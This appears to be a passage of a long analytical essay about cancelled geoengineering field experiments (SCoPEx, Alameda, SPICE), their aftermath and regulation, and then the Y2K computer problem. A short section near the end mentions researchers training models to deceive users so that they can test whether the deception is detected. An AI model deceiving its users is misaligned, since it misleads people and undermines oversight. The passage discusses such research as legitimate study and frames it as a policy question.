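The Keutsch Group, the Harvard laboratory that ran the project, planned to send a balloon carrying instruments and a pair of airboat propellers to an altitude of about 20 kilometres. The propellers would stir the air behind them into a column about a kilometre long and 100 metres across. The balloon would release between 100 grams and 2 kilograms of mineral dust into the column, then move slowly back and forth through it, for more than 24 hours if possible, to measure what happened. Two kilograms spread evenly through that volume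 would be about a quarter of a milligram per cubic metre.

The dust was to be calcium carbonate, which is found in limestone and toothpaste. Scientists know more about sulphate particles, because the stratosphere already contains some, but sulphates destroy ozone and heat the surrounding air. Calcium carbonate should absorb much less radiation, and laboratory work suggested that it might do less harm to ozone. But it does not occur naturally in the stratosphere, so nobody knew how it would react there. The researchers wanted measurements to correct their computer models, and warned that the models' limitations "may make the simulations look too good".

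The test posed very little physical danger. If the team had used sulphate instead, it would have released less sulphate than an airliner does in a minute. Balloonists routinely drop larger amounts of iron filings as ballast.

The flight that caused the dispute was meant to test the propellers, winch and communications, and would have carried no equipment for releasing particles. The team wanted to launch it in June 2021 from the Esrange Space Center near Kiruna, in northern Sweden. The team estimated that more than 300 stratospheric balloons had flown in 2019.

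The team said it chose Sweden because it needed a summer launch, favourable winds and a landing on thinly populated ground. It also said its American contractor, Raven Aerostar, had pulled out because it could no longer get launch services. The Saami Council's *Indigenous Peoples call on Harvard to shut down the SCoPEx project*, a June 2021 letter from Indigenous groups, says instead that Indigenous protests had ended the plan to fly in the United States. Harvard's explanation is more specific, but the letter's explanation would have been more damaging to the university.

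Campaigners wrote to Swedish ministers on 8 February 2021, and the Saami Council and its allies wrote to the project's advisory committee on 24 February. They complained that the team had signed an agreement with the Swedish Space Corporation without, as far as they knew, applying for permits or talking to the government, Swedish scientists or the Saami. Harvard had appointed the committee, almost all of its members were American citizens or residents, and none represented Sweden. The critics also argued that a flight without particles could not be treated separately, because its purpose was to make a later release possible.

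Their most substantial complaint was about what the researchers had written to the committee. The team had argued that no single project should have to settle whether solar geoengineering creates a moral hazard, whether using it would be ethical, who should decide, or whether research leads to deployment. It said that scientists in other fields did not have to answer such questions, and that the research would stop if this team had to. The signatories replied that these questions must come first because the technology is so dangerous. They wanted no further development without "full, global consensus on its acceptability".

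The state-owned Swedish Space Corporation said in its *Comment on a planned technical balloon test flight for the Harvard University* (2021) that the flight needed a recommendation from the Harvard committee, after which the company would make its own decision on legal and ethical grounds. In March the committee recommended suspending the flight until there had been thorough public engagement in Sweden, including with Indigenous people, and the Keutsch Group accepted this. Late that month the company, in agreement with Harvard, also decided not to conduct the flight that summer.

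The flight never took place. The team told the committee in August 2023 that it had suspended work. In March 2024, Shaw and Stock announced for Harvard in *An Update on SCoPEx* that Frank Keutsch, the lead scientist, was no longer pursuing the experiment, but they gave no reason.

Opponents claimed credit for the cancellation, which the ETC Group (2024), an earlier campaigner for a moratorium on nanomaterials, called a victory for civil society and Indigenous organisations. The evidence that opponents influenced the outcome is good for 2021, because the committee's recommendation came within weeks of the letter and addressed its complaint about consultation. It is much weaker for 2024, because nearly three years had passed and neither Harvard nor Keutsch publicly blamed the protests in the announcement. A long suspension can also end a project without anyone deciding to cancel it, as Watson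 had feared with SPICE.

In Legal Planet's *Reflections from a Member of the SCoPEx Advisory Committee* (2024), a former chair of the committee concluded that oversight has to be part of a project from the start. Harvard set up the committee in 2019, when SCoPEx was already under way and five years after the proposal was published. British overseers had admitted much the same mistake in 2011.

### Salt spray on an aircraft carrier

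The University of Washington's experiment was about clouds. Each droplet in a cloud forms around a tiny particle. If you add particles to a cloud without adding water, the same water forms more and smaller droplets, which have a larger total surface and reflect more light. The researchers' plan, attached to NOAA's *Initial Report on Weather Modification Activities*, gives the relation as

dA/dN = A(1 − A) / 3N

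where A is the fraction of sunlight the cloud reflects and N is the number of droplets in a cubic centimetre. A typical low cloud over the ocean reflects 45 per cent of sunlight. Doubling its droplets would raise that to about 51 per cent, if the amount of water in the cloud stayed the same.

Small droplets evaporate more easily, which can thin a cloud, but they are also slower to form rain, which can make it last longer. A few large salt particles can set off rain and leave the cloud darker. Pollution is already brightening clouds by accident, and the plan's estimate of the resulting cooling is 10 to 40 per cent of the warming from greenhouse gases. Narrowing that range would help scientists predict climate change even if nobody ever brightened clouds on purpose.

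In Alameda, on San Francisco Bay, the team set up a sprayer on the flight deck of the USS *Hornet*, an aircraft carrier that is now a museum. They wanted to check that the sprayer made particles of the right size and to see how the plume spread, which sensors would measure up to about 200 metres away. The test did not involve clouds. The sprayer would emit 200 grams of salt water a second, containing 7 grams of salt, so a 30-minute run would use 12.6 kilograms of salt.

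*Assessment of Approval Processes for Small-Scale Atmospheric Sea Salt Process Studies* (2024), a permit review the university commissioned from Farallon Strategies, noted that the study would emit far less than the 100 tons a year that would require a federal air permit. Reaching that limit would have taken about 250 full runs. The consultants also concluded, based on a letter from the museum's director, that the museum's existing permits covered the study, so the team needed nothing further from the city. Yet in the same review they advised teams planning future studies to consult local authorities in advance.

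Scientists reviewing the plan had also seen the danger. In a report dated 31 December 2023, one asked whether there was any local resistance, "founded or unfounded". Another was surprised that the team had emphasised geoengineering so much when the results would be useful to ordinary climate science. This reviewer wondered whether the team was deliberately trying to build a system for permitting such experiments and, citing SCoPEx, warned that the emphasis carried risks.

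The team knew the test might be controversial and had kept the details "tightly held", according to the news report *A trial of cloud-brightening technology sparks controversy in a California city*. City officials said they learned of the spraying from newspapers in April. The City of Alameda's *City responds to questions* (2024) says the city halted the spraying because it breached the museum's lease, but that nothing so far indicated a threat to health or the environment.

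Alameda Post's *Council Votes Unanimously to End Climate Experiment* reports that consultants hired by the city found "little to no risk" to people or wildlife and no potential to affect the local weather. City staff recommended letting the study continue, perhaps with air monitors, according to the *New York Times* report *California City Leaders End Cloud-Brightening Test, Overruling Staff*. After midnight on 5 June 2024, the council voted unanimously against letting the study continue.

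The City of Alameda's *City statement regarding small-scale atmospheric studies* (2024) lists the council's concerns. The researchers had not notified the city or the public, or approached the regional air and water agencies. Councillors also wanted more analysis of possible health effects and were uneasy about spraying so close to the public, especially young people, since the museum teaches about 14,000 students a year.

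Sarah Doherty, who directed the university's programme, told the council that the team had wrongly assumed the museum's permissions were enough. She also said the team had sprayed on six days, for less than three minutes each time. At the planned rate, each spray released at most about 1.3 kilograms of salt. Three of those days were in March, although the federal form gave 2 April as the start date. Nobody suggested that the early sprays hurt anyone, but such discrepancies would not have reassured Mayor Marilyn Ezzy Ashcraft, who complained of insufficient and sometimes conflicting information.

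After the vote, the team said the *Hornet* had offered an unparalleled opportunity to do the research "in a fully open and transparent way". That is hard to reconcile with how the test began. A public museum may well be a good place for open research, but only if people know about the research beforehand.

### The reasons officials and scientists gave

The table lists the reasons given by the people who stopped each test, not by the campaigners. It leaves out Harvard's final decision in 2024, for which nobody gave a reason.

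| Possible reason | SPICE, 2012 | SCoPEx flight, 2021 | Alameda, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm from the test itself | Not given | Not given | Council wanted more health analysis |
| Missing rules or consultation | No agreed rules; review not passed | No public engagement in Sweden | No notice to the city, public or regional agencies |
| Private gain | Patent application | Not given | Not given |
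| Harm from full-scale use | Not given | Not given | Not given |

Officially, fear of a climate catastrophe did not stop any of the three experiments, but it explains why people asked for so much consultation. A test that sprays two baths of water over a field would not normally need a panel that includes two social scientists. The Swedish Space Corporation had been launching balloons from Esrange since 1974, so people were objecting to the purpose of the SCoPEx balloon. Harvard now expects to use the SCoPEx platform for stratospheric research unrelated to geoengineering.

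The failures of consultation were still real, and the SPICE overseers, a former chair of the Harvard committee and Doherty all acknowledged mistakes. Better consultation would probably have helped most in Alameda, where Councilmember Malia Vella objected to "rewarding the fact that there was no disclosure" by approving the test afterwards. It would not have satisfied the ETC Group, which wants to stop all open-air experiments, or the Saami Council and its allies, who said there were no acceptable reasons for allowing SCoPEx in Sweden "or elsewhere".

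Most members of the public may be easier to persuade than the campaigners. When researchers asked people in Britain about the SPICE trial, almost all were willing to let it go ahead, although very few were comfortable with using particles in the stratosphere, so they evidently distinguished between a test and deployment.

### The critics' best case

The critics' best argument holds even if the tests were safe. A decision to change the planet's climate might never be put to a single vote. Scientists might approach it through a series of harmless experiments, each only a little larger than the last, so that objecting to any one of them seems unreasonable. By the time a test was big enough to be dangerous, companies, careers and perhaps military interests would be behind the programme. If so, it makes sense to object at the beginning, even to an experiment that uses only a hose and a balloon.

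In two of the three projects, opponents had some evidence that the test would lead to larger experiments. SPICE was testing a way to deliver particles, and somebody had already tried to patent it. A resident who thought the Alameda salt spray was a step towards larger experiments would have been right. It was the first of several phases, and the researchers had already written a proposal to spray real clouds over the ocean with enough salt to change them measurably. There was nothing sinister about the plan, which the team described in its federal filing.

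Nikki Reich of the Center for International Environmental Law also told the Alameda council that the effects of geoengineering cannot be tested at scale or undone, so any experiment must be either unnecessary or uncontrolled. She has a point about the worst dangers. A balloon flight could not show how dimming the Sun would affect the Indian monsoon, or what would happen if a programme stopped after fifty years.

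But Reich's dilemma leaves out the questions that scientists can answer on a small scale. Two kilograms of calcium carbonate would have been enough to learn how the dust reacts with the chemicals that destroy ozone, and a bad result could have ruled the material out. The Keutsch Group had also chosen a balloon partly because anyone deploying the technology would more likely use aircraft, so the experiment would do little to develop the means of delivery.

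Hunt replied that geoengineering is likely to be cheap, so somebody will probably try it whether or not anyone agrees on rules, and that calm research beforehand is better than "crisis management". He did not want geoengineering to happen and compared it to chemotherapy, which is unpleasant but better than dying of cancer. His argument is a good reason to study side effects but a weaker one to develop better equipment, which could make an unauthorised attempt easier.

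The existing international position slightly favours the researchers. One speaker in Alameda cited a 2010 global moratorium on large-scale solar geoengineering. The Keutsch Group quotes text from the Convention on Biological Diversity, a treaty on protecting species and habitats, in which governments are asked to prevent geoengineering that may affect biodiversity until there is "an adequate scientific basis" for it. Small, controlled studies are exempt if they are needed to gather specific data and have been thoroughly assessed. A ban on every outdoor experiment would make that scientific basis harder to obtain.

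The demand for full global consensus goes further still. In practice it would be a permanent ban, because nearly two hundred governments are very unlikely to agree on a technology whose risks scientists have not measured. People can reasonably want a ban, but arguing for one openly is clearer than presenting it as an unfinished consultation.

SilverLining's *Comment on Proposed Governance Framework for Harvard University's Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment* suggested a compromise in which the public would be consulted about investment in geoengineering and its possible use, but not about each study. SilverLining is an American non-profit that promotes this research and later became a partner in the Alameda test. Its proposal would spare a small team from settling the ethics of planetary cooling before launching a balloon. However, it would not have helped in Alameda, where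 the council wanted to know what a machine was spraying near schoolchildren. Residents can reasonably expect to be told about a local experiment even if others decide the wider question.

Shuchi Talati sat on the Harvard committee and founded a group that promotes public deliberation about geoengineering. In a later essay, she rejected both the researchers' claim that SCoPEx showed oversight to be an excessive burden and the campaigners' claim that good oversight is impossible. Her view fits the evidence from SPICE and Alameda fairly well, because much of the trouble there came from late or missing preparation. SCoPEx fits less well, because its team published the design and funding, promised not to seek patents and waited for the committee's approval, but the experiment still never flew.

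The critics' case is strongest against SPICE, which was testing delivery equipment and would have taught scientists little about the dangers. It is weakest against SCoPEx, because a few flights could have shown whether calcium carbonate damages the ozone layer less than sulphate does.

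## What followed the geoengineering cancellations

The campaigners who opposed these three tests hoped to hold back solar geoengineering as a whole. Since then, two private companies have entered the field, Mexico has announced a ban, three American states have passed bans, and a British government agency has committed £56.8 million to research on cooling the climate, some of it outdoors. The cancellations may help explain these developments, but so may continued warming, and several have other causes that are easier to document.

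### An earlier quarrel about iron in the sea

Scientists and campaigners had already had a similar dispute over ocean iron fertilisation. Large parts of the ocean are short of iron, so adding some makes algae bloom. The algae take up carbon dioxide, and if they sink when they die, the carbon can stay in the deep sea for centuries. Oceanographers ran a dozen trials in the open sea between 1993 and 2004.

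In 2007 an American company called Planktos announced that it would spread up to 100 tonnes of iron west of the Galápagos Islands and sell carbon credits. Campaigners objected, the company ran short of money, and it gave up early in 2008. That May, governments in the Convention on Biological Diversity agreed to prevent ocean fertilisation until the science was adequate, exempting only small studies in coastal waters. Oceanographers complained that the exemption was nearly useless because most iron-poor water is far from land. In October the governments in the London Convention and Protocol, the treaties on dumping at sea, allowed "legitimate scientific research" without confining it to the coast and opposed all other fertilisation. In 2010 they agreed on a procedure for assessing proposals.

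A German and Indian team set out in January 2009 to run an experiment called LOHAFEX. Germany's environment ministry wanted it stopped under the biodiversity decision, but the research ministry let it proceed after a short suspension and several independent reviews. The scientists added about six tonnes of iron to 300 square kilometres of the Southern Ocean. Algae bloomed, but small crustaceans ate many of them, and very little carbon sank. This was bad news for anyone hoping to sell carbon credits, and a ban on the experiment would have prevented them from learning it.

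Planktos appeared while scientists were free to experiment, partly because their experiments had made fertilisation look workable. The appearance of a commercial venture is therefore poor evidence that scientists have been shut out. The London rules did not keep entrepreneurs away. In 2012 Russ George, the founder of Planktos, helped a company owned by a Canadian village put about 100 tonnes of iron sulphate into the Pacific. Oceanographers ran no further fertilisation trials for more than a decade, although the rules permitted their research.

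### Make Sunsets and the Mexican ban

Make Sunsets, which Luke Iseman runs with Andrew Song, was the first company to sell solar geoengineering. In 2022, it released balloons of sulphur dioxide over Mexico to test what it calls "cooling credits", according to ECOticias' *In 2022, a California startup released sulfur dioxide balloons over Mexico* (2026). Nobody in Mexico had given permission. Iseman later said that one balloon hit a barbed-wire fence and burst at ground level.

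Make Sunsets counts a gram of sulphur dioxide as cancelling the warming from a tonne of carbon dioxide for one year, so a customer would have to buy another credit every year to keep cancelling the warming from the same tonne. By spring 2025 the company had launched 147 balloons and sold 128,000 credits, Inside Climate News' *As EPA Rolls Back Regulations for Large Industrial Polluters* reports. At a gram each, those credits would require 128 kilograms of sulphur dioxide. The company told the US Environmental Protection Agency it had released about 0.1 tons in total, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer*.

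These amounts are too small to affect the climate. Iseman points out that one flight from San Francisco to New York emits more than six kilograms of sulphur dioxide, so his balloons have released about as much as 15 or 20 such flights. But his total is roughly fifty times the largest release Harvard planned for SCoPEx, and scientists have learned almost nothing from his flights.

On 13 January 2023, Mexico's environment ministry and its science council, Conacyt, announced that they would prohibit solar geoengineering experiments and stop any under way. Conacyt's *La experimentación con geoingeniería solar no será permitida en México* (2023) cites the precautionary principle and harm from the aerosols. The government repeated the commitment in April. The EPA later claimed that Mexico had banned the company Make Sunsets itself, then withdrew the claim.

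Timothy Daly and two colleagues think Mexico targeted the wrong thing. *“Make Sunsets” in Mexico*, their paper, distinguishes experiments meant mainly to resolve uncertainty from those meant mainly to cool the Earth. By this test, SCoPEx was research and the balloons over Baja California were a very small deployment, but Mexico's announcement covers both research and deployment. Daly and his colleagues also analysed media coverage of the affair. Unintended effects on the planet made up 29 per cent of the risks mentioned and missing governance 16 per cent. Termination shock, the most dramatic danger, made up only 4 per cent.

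Mexico was clearly reacting to Make Sunsets, but it is much less clear that Make Sunsets was reacting to the cancellations. The dates fit, since Iseman launched his balloons a year after Harvard suspended its flight. But he has said Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock* partly inspired him, and since he did not ask Mexico for permission, he was probably not waiting for Harvard to finish its experiment either. Make Sunsets may not last much longer. *What happened to Make Sunsets?* (Kloosterman, 2026) reported in December 2026 that it had 13 months of cash left.

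### Stardust's particles

Stardust Solutions, a US-Israeli company, has far more money: $75 million raised so far, according to SRM360's *Stardust Reveals Its Particles for Climate Cooling*. It plans to win government contracts to make particles, spread them in the stratosphere and monitor them. SRM360 also notes that Stardust told investors in a 2023 presentation, which Politico obtained, that it had already tried out "test particles" at low altitude.

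For years Stardust would not say what its particles were made of. In May 2026 it released several papers describing two kinds, both based on silica, one with a core of calcium carbonate. Most of the papers had co-authors at leading universities, according to E&E News' *A closely guarded plan to cool Earth is revealed*, and the company is seeking patents. Before the release, David Keith, who had helped propose SCoPEx, told DW that a particle might be safe in the stratosphere but dangerous by the time it came down.

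Stardust has also written 14 pages of safety principles for the field. *Solar geoengineering startup sets its own rules* (Hiar, 2026) attributes this partly to the shortage of official ones. The company says deployment would be premature. The Alliance for Just Deliberation on Solar Geoengineering, which Shuchi Talati founded, gave the company some credit for this and for listening to criticism in public. But in *Reading the Signals*, the Alliance wrote that the coordinated release of papers, a new website and a presence in Washington looked "more like a campaign than a contribution to the literature".

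Harvard had wanted to test calcium carbonate too. If SCoPEx had flown, anybody could have compared Stardust's claims with the experiment's published measurements. Instead, a company that hopes to sell the particles is now one of the main sources of evidence about them. The Harvard cancellation did not create Stardust. Its investors are betting that governments will eventually pay for cooling, and they could have made that bet even if the Kiruna flight had gone ahead.

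### Chemtrails and the American bans

Tennessee, Louisiana and Florida have banned geoengineering research and deployment, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Should Not Dictate Research*. Legislators in 29 states introduced 70 such bills in the 2026 sessions, and one became law. Florida's ban covers the release of substances into the air "for the express purpose of affecting the temperature, weather, climate, or intensity of sunlight".

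The federation, which opposes the bans, blames them mainly on the "chemtrail" theory. Believers think the white trails behind aircraft contain chemicals that somebody is secretly spraying. The trails are mostly ice, formed when water vapour in the exhaust freezes. The Florida law supports the federation's explanation because it also requires officials to collect reports from residents who think they have seen geoengineering. A legislature worried only about future experiments would have little reason to include that requirement. But the ban itself covers something scientists have proposed, and a legislator can dislike that proposal without believing in chemtrails.

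The cancellations did little to bring about the bans. The chemtrail theory dates from the 1990s, and Tennessee's legislature passed its ban about two months before Alameda's city council voted. The experiments probably helped the bans more than their cancellation did, because believers in the theory could cite SCoPEx as proof that respectable scientists wanted to spray the sky.

Make Sunsets gave federal officials something real to act on. In April 2025 the EPA demanded information from the company, and EPA head Lee Zeldin called its sale of credits "climate extremism". In July the agency published web pages on geoengineering and aircraft trails. According to E&E News' *Zeldin confronts furor over weather tampering, vows ‘total transparency’*, the agency was not aware of any evidence of "nefarious activities". It criticized solar geoengineering instead. That month, Representative Marjorie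 Taylor Greene introduced a bill for a national ban, soon after floods in Texas that some people blamed on cloud seeding.

Existing federal rules are weak. A company that tries to change the weather must report it to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, but the agency can only collect the information. David Bookbinder, an environmental lawyer who had petitioned for stricter rules, told Inside Climate News that "there's no governance on geoengineering itself". He was less worried about two men with balloons than about someone who might release tons of material.

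A local government in Alaska has tried a rule that falls between banning weather modification and only requiring a form. In summer 2026 the cloud-seeding company Rainmaker surprised the town of Homer with tests. On 20 October the Kenai Peninsula Borough, which has almost 60,000 residents, passed a short law requiring anyone who modifies the weather or climate there to disclose the plan and get a permit, or pay a fine. The Federation of American Scientists' *Climate Permitting Works* (2026) contrasts this with Alameda and calls it the first such law in the world. It is not yet clear under the law how officials should decide on applications, so a hostile borough assembly could still refuse every one.

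### The proposal for a non-use agreement

In January 2022 a group of academics called for an international agreement not to use solar geoengineering. Governments that joined would agree not to fund its development, allow outdoor experiments, grant patents for it or deploy it. Hundreds of researchers have signed the call, and African environment ministers backed non-use in 2023, but no treaty exists.

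This proposal is more closely related to the cancellations than the state bans are, because it appeared ten months after the Harvard committee suspended the Kiruna flight and uses many of the Saami Council's arguments. The same opposition probably produced both the proposal and the cancellations. The academics wanted to prevent the technology from becoming normal, and they would have wanted this even if Harvard had flown its balloon.

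Interest in geoengineering has continued despite the cancellations. In October 2026 more than 250 people from six continents met in Reykjavik for a three-day conference on intervening in the climate. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) attributes the field's growing acceptance mainly to the speed of warming, since the United Nations now accepts that the 1.5°C limit is out of reach. If that is right, rising temperatures have weakened the stigma more than any improvement in oversight has.

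Governments would probably struggle to agree on a treaty. British researchers ran three two-day exercises in which 35 academics, officials and campaigners played governments and other parties negotiating over particles in the stratosphere. None of the three groups reached agreement. Players representing states used the unclear line between research and deployment to protect their own experiments, and the others often ignored the scientists. ARIA's *Who decides?* (2026), which describes the exercises, compares the difficulty to that of governing nuclear weapons and AI safety, where states also worry about who might act first.

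### Britain's second attempt

ARIA, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, is a British public body that funds risky research. In spring 2025 it announced 22 projects on cooling the climate, a few of which include outdoor experiments. Its rules address many of the complaints about the cancelled tests.

| Complaint about an earlier test | ARIA's rule |
|---|---|
| SPICE: somebody had applied for a patent | Teams make data public and license patents free for research |
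| SCoPEx: Harvard set up its committee five years after the proposal | ARIA set up its committee before it announced the projects |
| SCoPEx: nobody had consulted the Saami | Teams must consult local people before a site is final, and ARIA puts the test on hold if support is too weak |
| Alameda: the city learned of the spraying from newspapers | Legal and environmental assessments go to the community first |

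According to ARIA's *Programme oversight + governance*, the effects of an experiment must also disappear within 24 hours or be fully reversible, and nobody may release toxic material. The independent committee can recommend against funding, but ARIA's chief executive makes the decision. The chief executive must publish the committee's advice before the experiment starts and explain any departure from it, and committee members may criticise the result in public.

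The people involved are further evidence that ARIA learned from the earlier cases. Talati, who sat on Harvard's committee, now sits on ARIA's with Jack Stilgoe, a social scientist who has written at length about SPICE. Matthew Watson, who cancelled the SPICE balloon, leads a team that is building drones to fly through volcanic plumes. Hugh Hunt, also from SPICE, plans to send milligrams of mineral dust up on a balloon and bring the dust back without releasing any. The experiment could answer part of Harvard's question about how such materials change in the stratosphere, although a sealed sample cannot show how a plume spreads.

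The first experiment to pass the whole procedure pumps seawater onto Arctic ice to thicken it. ARIA's Oversight Committee (2025) recommended approval on 9 December, on condition that the team respected Indigenous rights and kept talking to local communities. ARIA's chief executive replied nine days later, and by February 2026 the team was working at Cambridge Bay in northern Canada. A second team is continuing earlier work on brightening clouds over the Great Barrier Reef. In April 2026, Symes (2026) wrote in *Exploring Climate Cooling* that the other three outdoor experiments were still in the first phase of planning and that no British site had been confirmed. Symes also praised the programme's rigour, but he directs it, so his praise is weaker evidence than the slow progress, which at least suggests that the teams are not rushing.

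So the rules have not yet been tested on the hardest kind of experiment. Pumping water onto ice in Nunavut is much less contentious than putting particles in the air over an English county, where residents might object however well the researchers consulted them.

### Whether people lose interest in cutting emissions

Fear of moral hazard kept many scientists away from geoengineering for years. Jessica Wan, a climate scientist at the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, gives it as one reason the subject was "pretty taboo for a long time" in an interview with O'Callaghan (2026), in *'It's extremely controversial'*. The fear rests partly on a claim about how people react to information, which researchers can test.

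In *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts* (2016), Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz tested whether people do less to reduce emissions after learning that particles sprayed into the stratosphere could cool the planet. They gave more than 650 people in Germany the chance to buy carbon offsets and told some of them about the technique first. Those people bought more offsets than the others, apparently because the idea alarmed them.

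Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo ran a larger test in *Moral hazards and solar radiation management* (2024), with a representative sample of 2,284 Americans. Some participants read about solar geoengineering, others about climate change in general or an unrelated topic. The researchers recorded how much of their earnings participants gave to climate charities, whether they clicked on petitions, and whether they supported a carbon tax. Reading about geoengineering made no significant difference, and the sample was big enough to rule out a large effect.

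In *Geoengineering and Climate Change Polarization* (2015), Dan Kahan and colleagues studied 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people in England. Participants who first read about geoengineering disagreed less along political lines than other participants about whether a study of climate change was valid. A sceptic who dislikes regulation may find it easier to accept a problem when one of the proposed remedies is technological.

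These are good studies of ordinary people, but moral hazard is more worrying among finance ministers and oil companies. A minister who already wants to delay a carbon tax can cite geoengineering research without being persuaded by it. The participants were also reading about an untested idea, and a successful field trial could be more reassuring. The results therefore weaken the case for keeping research out of public view, but they do not show what politicians would do with it.

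### Whether stopping the tests helped

The cancellations do not fully explain why companies and governments pursue geoengineering. Supporters of research often say that the cancellations left the field to less accountable people, and the sequence fits, because the companies came after the university teams stopped. But Planktos entered the field while research was going well, and neither Iseman nor Stardust's investors needed Harvard's project to fail. Lazard (2026) argues in *Planetary Power* that states and companies increasingly pursue these technologies for strategic advantage, a motive they would have whether or not the Swedish test had gone ahead.

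The cancellations removed the people who would have published their results. The rules that stopped SCoPEx applied only to scientists who had agreed to wait for a committee, while Make Sunsets kept launching. Even so, the Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports a Harvard researcher's finding that rogue players are unlikely to take control of the climate. The more likely harm is that a government will one day have to rely heavily on the seller's data when deciding whether to buy particles.

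There is good evidence from Britain for the opposite claim, that cancellation forced scientists to consult people properly. ARIA's rules match the earlier complaints too closely for coincidence, and some of the same people helped with them. Yet the team in Alameda did not tell the city about its experiment, even though two earlier ones had been cancelled. Researchers don't seem to learn much from failures elsewhere unless a funder makes consultation a condition of funding.

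The cancellations were also probably unnecessary. SPICE's overseers had already published their criticisms when Watson called off the test. Harvard's committee could have asked for consultation in Sweden and then allowed the flight. On balance, the opposition improved the rules for publicly funded research, mostly by exposing poor consultation, but losing the experiments, above all SCoPEx, left later decisions less well informed.

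### Restricting AI research that measures the danger

People who worry about AI may face a similar choice. Researchers sometimes train a small model to deceive its users to see whether anyone can detect the deception. Others test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. A legislator who has just heard that such systems are dangerous could easily restrict this research along with them.

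Florida's ban applies to people who release a substance on purpose to affect the climate, so it covers a scientist with a kilogram of chalk but not a power station that emits tonnes of sulphur as a by-product. A law against deliberately building deceptive AI would have the same problem. It would apply to researchers who study deception but not to a company whose product learned to deceive without the company intending it. An advocate would do better to ask for an exemption for small, published studies with independent review, and to have scientists check the wording, since the "coastal waters" exemption of 2008 allowed research mostly where it was not needed.

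The comparison fails because AI is already a large business. Solar geoengineering has hardly any customers, so stopping a small test might delay the whole technology. AI companies sell to a mass market and spend billions of dollars on new models. If a government stopped a university from studying deception, those companies would keep building, and the public would know less about what they had built. The critics' argument that small tests lead gradually to deployment is also weaker for AI because AI has already been deployed.

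Commercial scale also makes some restrictions more reasonable. A limit on the largest training runs would restrain the activity that creates the danger. Opponents of SCoPEx could not say the same of blocking an experiment with two kilograms of dust. The limit would still hinder research, because some dangerous abilities may appear only in the largest models, and researchers cannot measure them unless those models exist. Small AI experiments also do not always stay contained. The salt sprayed in Alameda fell out of the air, but a model trained to be harmful can be copied indefinitely if it leaks. An AI version of ARIA's rule that effects must vanish within 24 hours would therefore have to require security against leaks.

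## The Y2K computer problem and its reputation as a false alarm

Governments and companies believed the warnings about the year 2000 (Y2K) computer problem and spent hundreds of billions of dollars on it. Very little went wrong, and many people decided that there had never been a danger. The warnings may have been self-defeating, meaning that they prompted the work that prevented the harm. It is also possible that experts exaggerated a modest fault, since New Year's Day 2000 would have looked much the same in either case.

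### The missing digits

In the 1960s and 1970s programmers usually stored only the last two digits of a year, so 1998 became 98. Storage was expensive, and much of the data came on 80-column punched cards. Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, quotes Alan Greenspan, then head of the US central bank, as telling Congress that he had written such programs himself and never imagined they would last more than a few years. Thomas led international Y2K services at the consultancy Deloitte for several years in the 1990s, so he has a stake in the warning having been right.

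Programs that stored years as two digits could go wrong when they compared a date before 2000 with a later one. Suppose a bank made a loan in 1998 that was due in 2003. The loan lasts five years, but the program subtracts 98 from 03 and gets minus 95. It might then stop with an error or carry on with the wrong answer, as the blogger Bowen (2015) explains of a similar calculation. Programs could also put dates in the wrong order, because 00 comes before 99. An automated radio station in New Zealand kept repeating the 11 p.m. news from New Year's Eve because its computer treated 99 as later than 00.

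Related faults arose because some programmers had used the year 99 to mark the last record in a file, and others forgot that 2000 was a leap year. Programmers who assumed that every fourth year is a leap year handled 2000 correctly. Those who got it wrong knew that century years usually aren't leap years, but not that the ones divisible by 400 are.

Engineers called the work of finding and repairing these faults *remediation*. The thorough repair was to store all four digits of the year, so that the program subtracted 1998 from 2003 and got five. But a company that did this had to change every program, file and database that used the date, and coordinate the changes with every other company it exchanged that data with.

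The cheaper repair left the data unchanged and added a rule for working out the century. An engineer chose a *pivot year*, such as 20, and the program then read 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019 and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. This gives the correct length for the five-year loan but fails for a 25-year mortgage from 1998. The mortgage ends in 2023, which the program stores as 23 and reads as 1923, so it calculates a length of minus 75 years.

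A later pivot postpones the fault but causes errors at the other end. With a pivot of 50, the program can handle the mortgage, but it puts a 1948 birth in 2048. Some engineers used a range that moved forward with the current date, but two digits cannot cover more than 100 years. In 1992 Mary Bandar of Winona, in the United States, who was 104, received an invitation to join a class of four-year-olds because her birth year was recorded as 88. Two companies with different pivots could also read the same date differently, one taking 35 as 1935 and the other as 2035. Thomas said in 2017 that nobody knew how many systems with a pivot would still fail.

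### What people predicted

John Hamre, the US deputy defence secretary, expected Y2K to be more of an annoyance than a critical problem. But the research company Forrester predicted serious failures in essential systems at 300 of the world's largest corporations and slight damage at half of all corporations, according to Archives of IT.

Senator Robert Bennett of Utah chaired the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem. FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report* quotes him in June 1998 as not knowing whether to expect "a bump in the road" or a major worldwide recession. The committee's first report, *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, warned in February 1999 that a loss of faith in banks or investments could throw the economy into turmoil even if most computers worked.

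*The Y2K scare*, by the Australian economist John Quiggin (2005), collects some of the darkest forecasts. It cites Edward Yardeni, who told the Senate in 1997 that he expected severe economic damage. Others expected "The End of The World As We Know It" (TEOTWAWKI). Some of these writers, including the Christian fundamentalist Gary North, gave the bug a religious meaning, and many hoped that a simpler and better society would follow.

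John Koskinen, who ran President Clinton's Y2K council, used the same phrase in January 2000, when he said that the world as people knew it would have ended if they had done no more than they had by early 1998. This sounds as extreme as North's prediction, but a quiet New Year couldn't refute it, because people had done much more by then. Bennett's forecast was a little easier to test, because he had thought major problems were possible even if every organisation in America repaired its own computers. No such problems occurred.

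### What it cost

The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem gathered several spending estimates in its final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000). The Australian figure is from Quiggin.

| Spending covered | Estimate | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| US federal government | $8.34 billion | Office of Management and Budget |
| US government and business | About $100 billion | Department of Commerce |
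| United States | $134 billion | International Data Corporation |
| United States | $150–225 billion | Gartner Group |
| World | $320 billion | International Data Corporation |
| World | $500 billion | A *Newsweek* journalist |
| Australia | A$12 billion | Australian government |

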